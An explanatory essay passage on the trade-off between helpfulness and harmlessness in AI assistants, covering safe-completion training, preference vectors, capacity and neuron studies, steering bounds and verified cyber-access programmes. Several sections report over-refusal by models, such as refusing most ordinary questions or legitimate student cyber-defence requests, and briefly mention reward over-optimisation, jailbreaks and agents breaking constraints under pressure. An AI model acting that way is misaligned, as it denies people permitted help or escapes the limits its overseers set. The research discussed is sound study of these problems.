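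A small human evaluation is more favourable to the new method. Volunteers ranked answers to questions from the same test sets. Preference vectors won 52% of comparisons on harmlessness, close to Safe RLHF's 55%, but 78% on helpfulness, against Safe RLHF's 32%. Greater leniency does not easily explain such a large gap in helpfulness when harmlessness is similar.

Liang and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning methods had over-optimised harmlessness, as happened with Anthropic's early assistants in 2022. Another of their experiments supports this. When they built the same preference vectors from models trained with PPO instead of DPO, refusal of ordinary questions rose from 10% to 70%. Yet the preference models' scores rose from 2.0 to 2.5 for helpfulness and from 3.3 to 5.9 for harmlessness. It's hard to see how an assistant that declines most ordinary questions could be more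 helpful, so reinforcement learning had probably produced answers that the preference models scored too highly. If so, no choice of weight or limit would have solved the problem, because the scores were wrong.

The PPO vectors may also have been too strong. Liang and colleagues could have tested this by reducing $\eta_2$ until the PPO and DPO versions were equally harmless, then comparing refusals. Some trade-off remains with their method. They report mild losses on one goal when they strengthen the other, and more interference when they add vectors for honesty and counselling.

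### Why a yes-or-no refusal fails

OpenAI's researchers began their work on safe completions with a mistake by o3. They gave it two prompts that asked for the same specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 supplied the numbers when the prompt read like an engineering problem, but refused when the prompt opened by asking how to light the material. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, and the difference in wording was very little evidence of who was asking.

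*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* attributes this brittleness to refusal training, which teaches a model when to refuse rather than what makes an answer unsafe. The model has to guess the user's intention and then either comply fully or refuse, and both are poor choices for a dual-use request. A model that never discusses virology turns away students and researchers, while a more permissive one may give an attacker a working procedure. Explaining the principles without the quantities would often serve most people well, but training a model only to comply or refuse does little to encourage such answers.

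For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed both stages of safety training. In the imitation stage, a reasoning model receives a request and the written policy for that kind of harm. It answers directly, gives high-level guidance without operational detail, or declines with a brief reason and some alternatives. Another model discards unsafe answers. GPT-5 then learns to reproduce the remaining answers, and the reasoning behind them, from the requests alone.

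In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0, for a severe or definite violation of the policy, to 1, for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. Some invented scores show what this favours:

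| Answer to a dual-use request | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reasons for declining, with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A good overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A bare refusal gets as little reward as dangerous instructions do, so the assistant has a strong incentive to find something safe and useful to say. The product also applies to each answer separately, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however careful the assistant is with other users. Under a limit on *average* harm, the assistant can make up for a dangerous answer to one user by being extra careful with others.

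OpenAI describes the method as maximising helpfulness within the constraints of its safety policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores only approximates that, since in the table the answer with a borderline detail scores higher than a perfectly safe one. Multiplication also can't move an assistant past the frontier for average helpfulness and average safety, so any such improvement has to come from the other changes: grading violations by severity, giving credit for indirect help and allowing more kinds of answer.

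OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model was meant to refuse any request that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. Some of GPT-5's extra helpfulness may therefore come from a more permissive rule rather than a better training method. The user's intention still counts, so if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

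### Safe completions against refusals

In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. One got refusal training and the other got safe-completion training, but they had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other later training data. The researchers also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

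Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by their apparent intent.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety of GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
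| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

Helpfulness scores rose most on malicious requests, where a higher score means the least. On the researchers' scale, a bare refusal scores 1, some safety education scores 2, and a useful alternative scores 3. A model therefore gains a point or two by explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives, without giving a malicious user anything they asked for. This makes the assistant less evasive, but it doesn't recover help that refusal training had wrongly withheld. Some of those users may have had good reasons for asking, though, because the model that sorted the prompts tended to label arguably dual-use ones as malicious.

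The small gain on dual-use requests may be an underestimate, because the helpfulness average leaves out unsafe answers. Suppose a refusal-trained model answers 80 of 100 requests safely, with an average score of 3.5, and gives dangerous details for the other 20. A second model gets the same average on those 80 and gives safe, partial answers to the other 20, each scoring 2. Its overall average is 3.2, so it looks less helpful even though it answered 20 more requests safely.

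A separate test used 620 prompts about biological risks, including some harmless ones that sounded dangerous. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and about half a point more helpful. This test is better evidence about dual-use requests, which make up most of the high-risk questions in biology.

Mistakes also became less serious. About 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to the biology prompts posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail may still break the policy, but it tends to reveal less when it does.

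Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins. These results aren't broken down by intent, so better-worded refusals to malicious requests could account for part of the lead.

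### How much of the trade-off came from the method

OpenAI has kept the approach and now treats safe completion as a main measure of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy on difficult conversations drawn from real use. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while being more helpful on legitimate ones. The new model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless or judgemental caveats. But it is also more capable and had other new safety training, so the improvement can't be credited to safe completions alone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still includes safe-completion tests for ordinary conversations and agents.

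*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not change which requests a model refuses. It steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, which would capture much of the gain OpenAI measured on malicious requests without changing how a model handles dual-use ones.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that part of the old trade-off came from the method. The safe-completion model was at least about as safe as the refusal model for every kind of intent and more helpful, so a looser threshold can't explain the result. It was slightly less safe only on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the researchers think the harms were mostly minor. However, OpenAI changed the kinds of answer, the grading of violations and the credit for indirect help at once. Adding these changes one at a time would show which mattered. A useful first run would keep the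 yes-or-no decision but reward better explanations, because that alone might produce most of the gain on malicious requests.

The comparison doesn't show that the whole trade-off was an artefact. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the pyrotechnics prompt, it withheld the specifications because it couldn't distinguish a licensed technician from someone building a bomb. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead, and offered a circuit template with the numbers left blank. This is far better than a bare refusal, but a licensed technician who wanted the calculation would have got more from o3.

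## Model size and competition inside the network

A network may also trade helpfulness for harmlessness because it is too small to represent both. If this capacity hypothesis is right, the conflict should shrink as models grow, even when the labels and rewards stay the same.

A toy preference model shows how this could happen. Let $d$ be how detailed and practical an answer is, and suppose the model can only learn a score of the form $r = w\,d$. Comparisons about recipes push $w$ up, because people prefer the detailed answer, and comparisons about bombs push it down. If the two kinds are equally common and equally consistent, training settles on $w = 0$ and the model has no preference at all. A slightly larger model can also represent whether a request is dangerous, with $h = 1$ if it is and $h = 0$ if it isn't:

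$$r = d\,(1 - 2h)$$

Now detail raises the score of a recipe and lowers the score of bomb instructions, so the conflict disappears. A real network has to estimate $h$ and will still make mistakes on requests near the boundary.

Anthropic's 2022 results fit the prediction, since the 52B preference model depended much less on the mix of data than the small ones did. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) attributes the alignment tax to networks being too narrow. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each word. In five model families, benchmark scores were negatively correlated, but the correlations became strongly positive when the researchers divided the scores by each model's width. For the Pythia family, the correlation went from −0.99 to +0.96.

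Dividing the scores by relative width could have produced this result by itself. Suppose one score falls from 60 to 40 and another rises from 30 to 50 as width quadruples. After the division, the first falls from 60 to 10 and the second falls from 30 to 12.5. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that width causes the tax.

### Fifty-four preference models

Eshaan Tanwar and Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen ran a more direct test in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained preference models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained every version three times, for a total of 54 models. Each model then had to pick the best answer in 17 helpfulness tasks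 and 8 harmlessness tasks.

To measure what mixed training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. If the helpful-only and harmless-only models get 80 items right between them, and the mixed model gets 50 of those 80 right, retention is 0.625. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which the researchers take as evidence of substantial interference between the goals. The table shows how often each model chose correctly on some of the tasks.

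| Task | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 96% | 16% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Worse answer looks better (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23% | 74% | 21% | 0.24 |
| Dangerous requests | 0% | 96% | 42% | 0.43 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should answer | 91% | 6% | 64% | 0.68 |

Retention exaggerates the loss. The specialists often make opposite choices, so at least one of them is right on nearly every question, and a mixed model could reach a retention of 1 only by matching the correct specialist every time. Three models that guessed at random between two answers would have a retention of 0.5 even with no conflict between goals. On one set of chat tasks, where all three kinds of model scored about 50%, retention was 0.56.

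Some of what the mixed models appeared to lose may not have been worth keeping. The harmless-only models picked the worse answer to ordinary instructions 84% of the time, so they had apparently learned to prefer unhelpful answers. That preference helps on LLMBar's adversarial tasks, where the worse answer looks more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the harmless-only models' success there as robustness to misleading answers, but this bias could explain it just as well.

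Mixed training also taught the models to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which neither specialist had much reason to learn. If we count a preference for the refusal as a refusal, the signal-detection measure $d'$ on XSTest is 0.2 for the helpful-only models, 0.6 for the harmless-only models and 1.4 for the mixed ones.

However, the mixed models were less accurate than the specialists on unseen comparisons of the kind they had trained on. The next table gives the gap between the specialists' average accuracy and the mixed model's, along with the mixed model's $d'$ on XSTest.

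| Model | Mixed model's deficit | $d'$ of mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 6.1 points | 0.9 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 4.0 points | 1.7 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 1.0 point | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.8 points | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 5.9 points | 1.4 |

SmolLM2's results fit the capacity hypothesis, and its deficit almost vanishes at 1.7B parameters. GPT-2's results don't fit, but it may simply have trained badly. Its largest model was no better than the medium one even when trained on helpfulness alone, and its mixed runs varied widely.

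### Neurons that both goals use

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. They ranked each model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, by how strongly they responded to the comparisons for each goal, and kept the top 10%. About half of the neurons tied to either goal were tied to both. Random sets with the same spread across layers overlapped by 30%, so much of this overlap would be expected by chance.

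They next ablated, or switched off, the neurons tied to each specialist's own goal. The harmless-only models lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers conclude that neurons serving one goal suppress the other.

Ordinary damage to the model would produce much the same result. When given dangerous requests, the helpful-only models preferred the refusal 0.2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Anything that makes such a model guess more will raise that score and lower its highest scores, and ablation did shrink the gaps between the scores of good and bad answers.

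In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons tied to only one goal lowered scores by about a point at most. But if two equally large sets share half of their combined neurons, the shared group is twice as large as the group unique to either set, so some of the difference comes from removing more neurons.

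The best evidence of conflict comes from patching, which means copying the activity of chosen neurons from one model into another. The researchers patched the shared neurons of the mixed model with activity from the helpful-only model, and separately with activity from the harmless-only model. They scored the result +1 if both patches moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry incompatible signals, but this is clear only on tasks that test whether the model should refuse.

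Limited capacity could explain this, but contradictory labels would also produce it. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the "more harmless" answers in these data were nonsense or confused apologies, or were themselves harmful. A model trained on them has to learn that a clear, relevant answer is good in one half of the data and often bad in the other. Any neuron that detects clear answers would then need to raise the score in the first half and often lower it in the second, however many spare neurons the network had.

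Repeating the study with new labels and larger models would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could relabel the harmlessness comparisons to rank a clear explanation above a confused apology, drop the pairs in which both answers are bad, and retrain all three kinds of model at each size. If the labels caused the patching conflict, it should fade even in the 135M models. If limited capacity caused it, the conflict should persist after relabelling in the small models and fade only in the large ones.

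### Conflict in some attention heads

Preference models only score answers. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for competition in assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier words feed into the model's processing of each new one. For each head $h$, they compared the gradient for refusing harmful prompts with the gradient for answering general-knowledge questions:

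$$O(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},\,g_{\text{util}})}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposed. The researchers also switched off each head and ranked the heads from 0 to 1 by how much this changed the model's general accuracy ($R_{\text{gen}}$) and its refusals ($R_{\text{safe}}$). The conflict score combines all three:

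$$C(h) = O(h)\,e^{R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{safe}}}$$

A head with $O = 0.6$ that ranks at 0.9 for general accuracy and 0.3 for refusals scores 1.09, but it scores 0.33 if the two ranks are swapped. So a "high-conflict" head may just be one that matters a lot for general ability.

Cai and colleagues then trained each assistant on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, while updating only a quarter of the heads. Each cell gives the average general score, then the average safety score.

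| Model | Before | All heads | Random quarter | High-conflict quarter | Low-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 / 67 | 37 / 91 | 58 / 94 | 56 / 92 | 61 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 / 57 | 50 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 55 / 77 | 73 / 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 / 50 | 26 / 73 | 31 / 66 | 19 / 70 | 33 / 65 |

In Qwen, updating the high-conflict heads lowered general ability by 22 points, while updating the low-conflict heads lowered it by only 4 and produced a safer model. The extra safety therefore can't require a loss as large as 22 points. But updating a random quarter of the heads came within 4 points of updating the low-conflict quarter in every model, so most of the improvement over training all the heads came from training fewer of them. The gap between high- and low-conflict heads in Qwen remained when the researchers also removed conflicting parts of the gradient, an approach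 similar to the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

The score predicted the loss of ability with correlations of 0.73 or more, but each correlation is based on only four groups of heads. With so few points, a correlation must be about 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Forgetting may also explain much of the loss. A fully trained model answered a sum about frogs with just "66" (the answer is 81), while the low-conflict version worked through the steps. As with the reasoning models trained on one-line refusals, the training may have taught the fully trained model to skip its working. Cai and colleagues didn't train a version on neutral data, which would have tested this.

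A finer-grained experiment also found that the two goals depend on partly separate weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) took models of up to 32 billion parameters and set to zero the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. This removed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in an 8B model. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under jailbreaks, while general ability largely survived. The same procedure failed to isolate factual knowledge, so not every ability can be separated this way.

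The separation was clearer after alignment training than before, which suggests that training can reduce the overlap without making the network larger. But the pruned models refused more harmless requests, including questions about financial advice, so some overlap remained near the boundary.

### Are the two gradients opposed?

Yao (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap*, presenting a theorem that the gradients for capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned" in highly capable models, so that training for one works against the other. If so, the conflict would be worse in larger models.

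The paper supports this with a two-sentence proof sketch. The sketch assumes that capability comes from learning broad statistical patterns and that safety consists of sharp, arbitrary exceptions to them. Under these assumptions, training for capability smooths the exceptions away. The paper proves many of its other theorems at greater length, but the sketch for this one doesn't derive either gradient. The assumptions also fail in familiar cases. A model that understands language better can more easily distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person, which makes it both more capable and better at refusing the right requests.

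Opposed gradients wouldn't show that the trade-off was severe, either. Suppose perfect training has brought a model to the frontier, where no small change to its weights would make it both more helpful and more harmless. If neither goal's gradient is zero, the two must point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise some small step would improve both. The gradients would therefore be opposed however helpful and harmless the model had become.

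Opposition is also hard to measure, because a cosine near zero is poor evidence of either conflict or agreement. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so almost everything looks perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports whole-model cosines of around 0.006 even where a meaningful relationship existed, so it compares only the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most.

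Measurements of a model's internal activity suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness are not generally opposed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) identifies directions in this activity for seven traits. The directions for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction) tend to point the same way, and away from those for sycophancy and power-seeking. These directions represent broad traits rather than training gradients, so helpfulness and harmlessness could still conflict over a particular request.

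Two skills that don't conflict at the start of training can still come to interfere with each other. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes safety. It proves that, under certain conditions, changes in the gradient as the weights move steer training towards the few directions that safety depends on. Random updates, by contrast, would be less likely to touch those directions in a larger network. The drift grows with the square of training time and the damage with the fourth power, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The proof requires a particular kind of coupling between the new task and safety, and it covers only early training.

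### A cost that rises with the square of the push

Steering offers a cleaner mathematical account of the trade-off, though for a different method. Instead of training the model, developers add a fixed vector to its internal activity while it answers. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove bounds on both the gain and the loss. Let $B$ be the model's probability of behaving as intended minus its probability of not doing so, $P$ its probability of answering an unrelated question correctly, and $r$ the strength of the steering. In simplified notation, and with the second bound in its tightest form:

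$$B \ge \tanh(a\,r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0) \qquad\qquad P \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2r^2\right)}$$

$B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering, and $a$ and $k$ depend on the model and the question. The researchers estimated $a$ at between 0.1 and 3 and $k$ at between 0.1 and 0.66. With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, a model that starts by refusing a quarter of harmful requests and answering 60% of ordinary questions correctly would have these limits:

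| Strength of steering | Harmful requests refused, at least | Ordinary questions right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 33% |

At first, alignment rises roughly in a straight line with the strength of the push, while helpfulness falls with the square of the strength, so a gentle push adds a lot of safety with little loss of helpfulness. Increasing the strength from 2 to 4 raises refusals by 5 points and lowers accuracy by 17 points. Wolf and colleagues found curves of this shape in Llama 2 13B, using multiple-choice questions and coding problems to measure helpfulness. They didn't measure over-refusal.

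The loss of helpfulness follows from an assumption that steering moves the model randomly toward right or wrong answers on unrelated questions. Such random changes make a model that usually answers correctly less accurate. Training needn't have this effect, because it takes many small steps and can correct errors from earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues make the same point and expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better. Their result shows that steering, one way of making a model safer, inherently reduces helpfulness, but the result can't be extended to RLHF.

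### Models above 50 billion parameters

Meta has come closest to a controlled test of how capacity affects large assistants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. The larger model also balanced unsafe answers and false refusals better, which Meta attributes to its greater ability to distinguish hostile requests from borderline ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) found a similar pattern within the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families, where training models to reflect on a request before refusing it reduced false refusals more in the larger models.

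Canale tested models of up to 72B parameters, using a single training recipe for each risk, and fitted the computing needed to reach a fixed safety target as a power of model size. For training Qwen2.5 models to stop stating risky intentions, the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed only about three times as much computing. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The results for flattery and for a planted backdoor were inconclusive, and the favourable trends weakened among the largest models. These results do not measure how much helpfulness a model loses when it is made safe.

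Other comparisons show that size alone doesn't make a model safer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary DPO training left the 8B Qwen3 model much less safe than the 1.7B model, while a version that presented the examples in stages kept harmful answers roughly constant. The researchers trained each model only once. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets and compared larger and smaller models in two families. The larger model behaved better in one family and worse in the other.

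The leading commercial models do well on both harmlessness and helpfulness. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, and Claude, GPT-5 and the better Gemini models broke safety rules least often without refusing more harmless instructions than less safe models did. The developers of these models don't publish model sizes. They also spend heavily on alignment, which *Code Red!* (2025) raises as a confound in its own finding that larger models give fewer harmful answers to programming requests.

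Training data can matter more than model size. In Kim and Kim's experiment, removing the stock refusals from Llama-3.1-8B's safety examples reduced over-refusal by 32 points, while switching to the 70B model but keeping them reduced it by only 11.

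## Requests whose harm depends on who is asking

Better labels, examples and rewards help an assistant tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and so does a larger network, but none of them helps when the two requests are identical. A security analyst who finds malware on a company's server may ask how that kind of malware survives a restart. Somebody writing malware may ask the same question in the same words. An assistant that sees only the words has to treat both people alike.

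When a malicious user and a benign user send the same request, an assistant can't tell them apart from the request alone, however good its training data is (in signal-detection terms, $d'$ is zero). Training can still teach the assistant roughly how many of the people who send that request are malicious and how much damage an answer could do.

### When an answer is worth giving

Let $p$ be the share of people sending a message who are malicious, $b$ the benefit of an answer to each honest user, and $H$ the harm that each malicious user does with it. If the assistant answers everyone, the average gain per request is $(1-p)b$ and the average loss is $pH$. If it refuses everyone, there is no gain and no loss. It should therefore answer when

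$$(1-p)\,b > pH$$

We can set $b$ to 1 and measure $H$ in the same units. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious. If $H$ is 500, the expected gain from answering is 0.999 and the expected loss is 0.5, so the assistant should answer. If $H$ is 5,000, the expected loss rises to 5 and the assistant should refuse, which denies help to the 999 users in every 1,000 who are honest.

Answering becomes worthwhile again if the company verifies who its users are and cuts the malicious share to one in 10,000. It also becomes worthwhile if the assistant gives a partial answer, as safe-completion training encourages, that keeps 70% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm.

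| Situation | $p$ | $H$ | Gain | Loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | 0.001 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Severe harm | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 5 | Refuse |
| Severe harm, verified users | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Severe harm, partial answer | 0.001 | 500 (10% of 5,000) | 0.699 | 0.5 | Answer in part |

Answering at random doesn't help, because an assistant that answers a fraction $q$ of these requests gets $q$ times the net result of answering them all, so the best $q$ is always 0 or 1. The trade-off can therefore change only if the amount of information about the user or the set of possible answers changes.

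Both $b$ and $H$ measure the difference the assistant makes, so $H$ is small if a malicious user could find the same instructions in a library, as is $b$ if an honest user could. Both tend to grow as models improve, and a request that was worth answering when a model could only summarise public advice may not be once the model can write a working attack. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to code review and patching after tests showed that it could develop exploits, including two for previously unknown flaws.

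The rule is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. With $b = 1$ and $H = 5{,}000$, the choice changes when the malicious share $p$ passes one in 5,001. Nobody can measure a share that small precisely, because malicious users hide their purpose. Two developers with the same values could reasonably choose opposite policies because one guesses that $p$ is one in 10,000 and the other guesses one in 1,000.

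### When users explain themselves

The easiest way to learn more about a user is to let them explain. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much help users regain by doing so. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. For each request, the researchers wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that such a user would want. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 assistants, and other models judged the answers.

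The table averages the results over the 14 assistants. The harm score runs from 1 to 5.

| What the user did | Checklist covered | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked without explaining | 24% | 1.7 |
| Stated the purpose in the same message | 53% | 2.1 |
| Continued the conversation without explaining | 35% | 2.4 |
| Explained during the conversation | 60% | 3.2 |

When users gave no reason, the assistants left out about three quarters of the information, although they evidently had much of it. When users stated their purpose at the start, the assistants gave more than twice as much. Thirteen of the 14 assistants gave even more when users explained over several turns, but part of that gain came from the extra turns. The scoring counted information from any answer in a conversation, so coverage rose by 11 points on average even when the user explained nothing.

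After users explained themselves, the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer also rose, from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. These figures overstate the effect of the explanations, because more turns give an assistant more chances to say something harmful. Still, the averages suggest that stating the purpose in the first message is the safest way to recover help. Within conversations, giving a reason raised coverage by about as much as asking again with the purpose included, but added less than half as much harm. Arguing with a refusal lowered coverage.

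The simulated users were all honest, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant *should* believe them. Bayes' rule gives the new malicious share, $p'$, after a user makes a claim:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{honest})}$$

A user's claim about themselves would cut the malicious share from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 only if honest users were ten times as likely to make it as malicious ones. Anybody can type that they are taking a marketing course. Once people know that this claim gets the assistant to help, malicious users will be as likely to make it as honest ones, and it will no longer help distinguish between them.

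An explanation can still help by narrowing the request. A marketing student needs to know how parody accounts work and what the platform's rules are, and an assistant can tell anyone that at little risk. Since Zheng and colleagues removed dangerous items from their checklists, much of the help the assistants first withheld was probably safe to give to everybody. That part of the loss doesn't come from the conflict between helping honest users and refusing malicious ones.

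Assistants can also treat a user's explanation as a warning sign. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 messages from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware.

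Students who said they were authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed the statement from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have caused many of the refusals. The paper's percentages imply that only about 140 messages contained such a statement. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for messages that combined the statement with words like "exploit", but that figure seems to be based on about ten messages.

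Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. By Bayes' rule, that suspicion is correct if malicious users make such claims more often than honest users do, but it is badly wrong in a competition where everyone is honest. The same sentence can raise $p$ in one setting and lower it in another, and a model given only the sentence cannot distinguish the two settings.

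### Checking who is asking

A passport or a company's registration number is harder to fake than a typed claim about who one is, so developers have begun to let the assistant's answer depend on the user's account as well as on the request.

OpenAI's programme for security work had three levels of access by May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the responses differ when a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a common web-programming library. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or declines to write the exploit and offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, this version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for users with stronger verification,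 carries out the test. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and doesn't intend it to be much more capable. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's programme, which was open to more users, with Anthropic's, which initially gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has since opened its programme to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the rules that have applied since October 2026:

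| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

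The potential benefit is large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, whose partners have had access to Mythos models, verified at least 129,000 software flaws.

Verification puts some of the burden on users, who have to prove that they qualify. An individual may need to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also generally keeps approved users' data to look for misuse. Users on the free plan can't apply, and approved users may still be refused help with work that their level permits.

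Checking identity doesn't reduce $p$ to zero either, because an employee may turn against an employer or a criminal may steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore asks organisations to use secure logins and, where it allows access keys, to replace them often. Monitoring also helps reduce $H$, since a company that notices an attack early can cut off the account. The malicious share of approved users is hard to observe, because someone who passes the checks and hides their purpose looks like any other customer.

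Verification can make things worse for people who don't go through it. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, one of them malicious, with $H$ at 500, the assistant should answer. If 900 of the honest users become verified and move to a separate service, the malicious user is one of the 100 who remain. The average loss from answering then rises to 5, while the gain is 0.99, so the assistant should refuse. The 99 honest users who remain lose access although nothing about them has changed. Some of them may be students or hobbyists without credentials.

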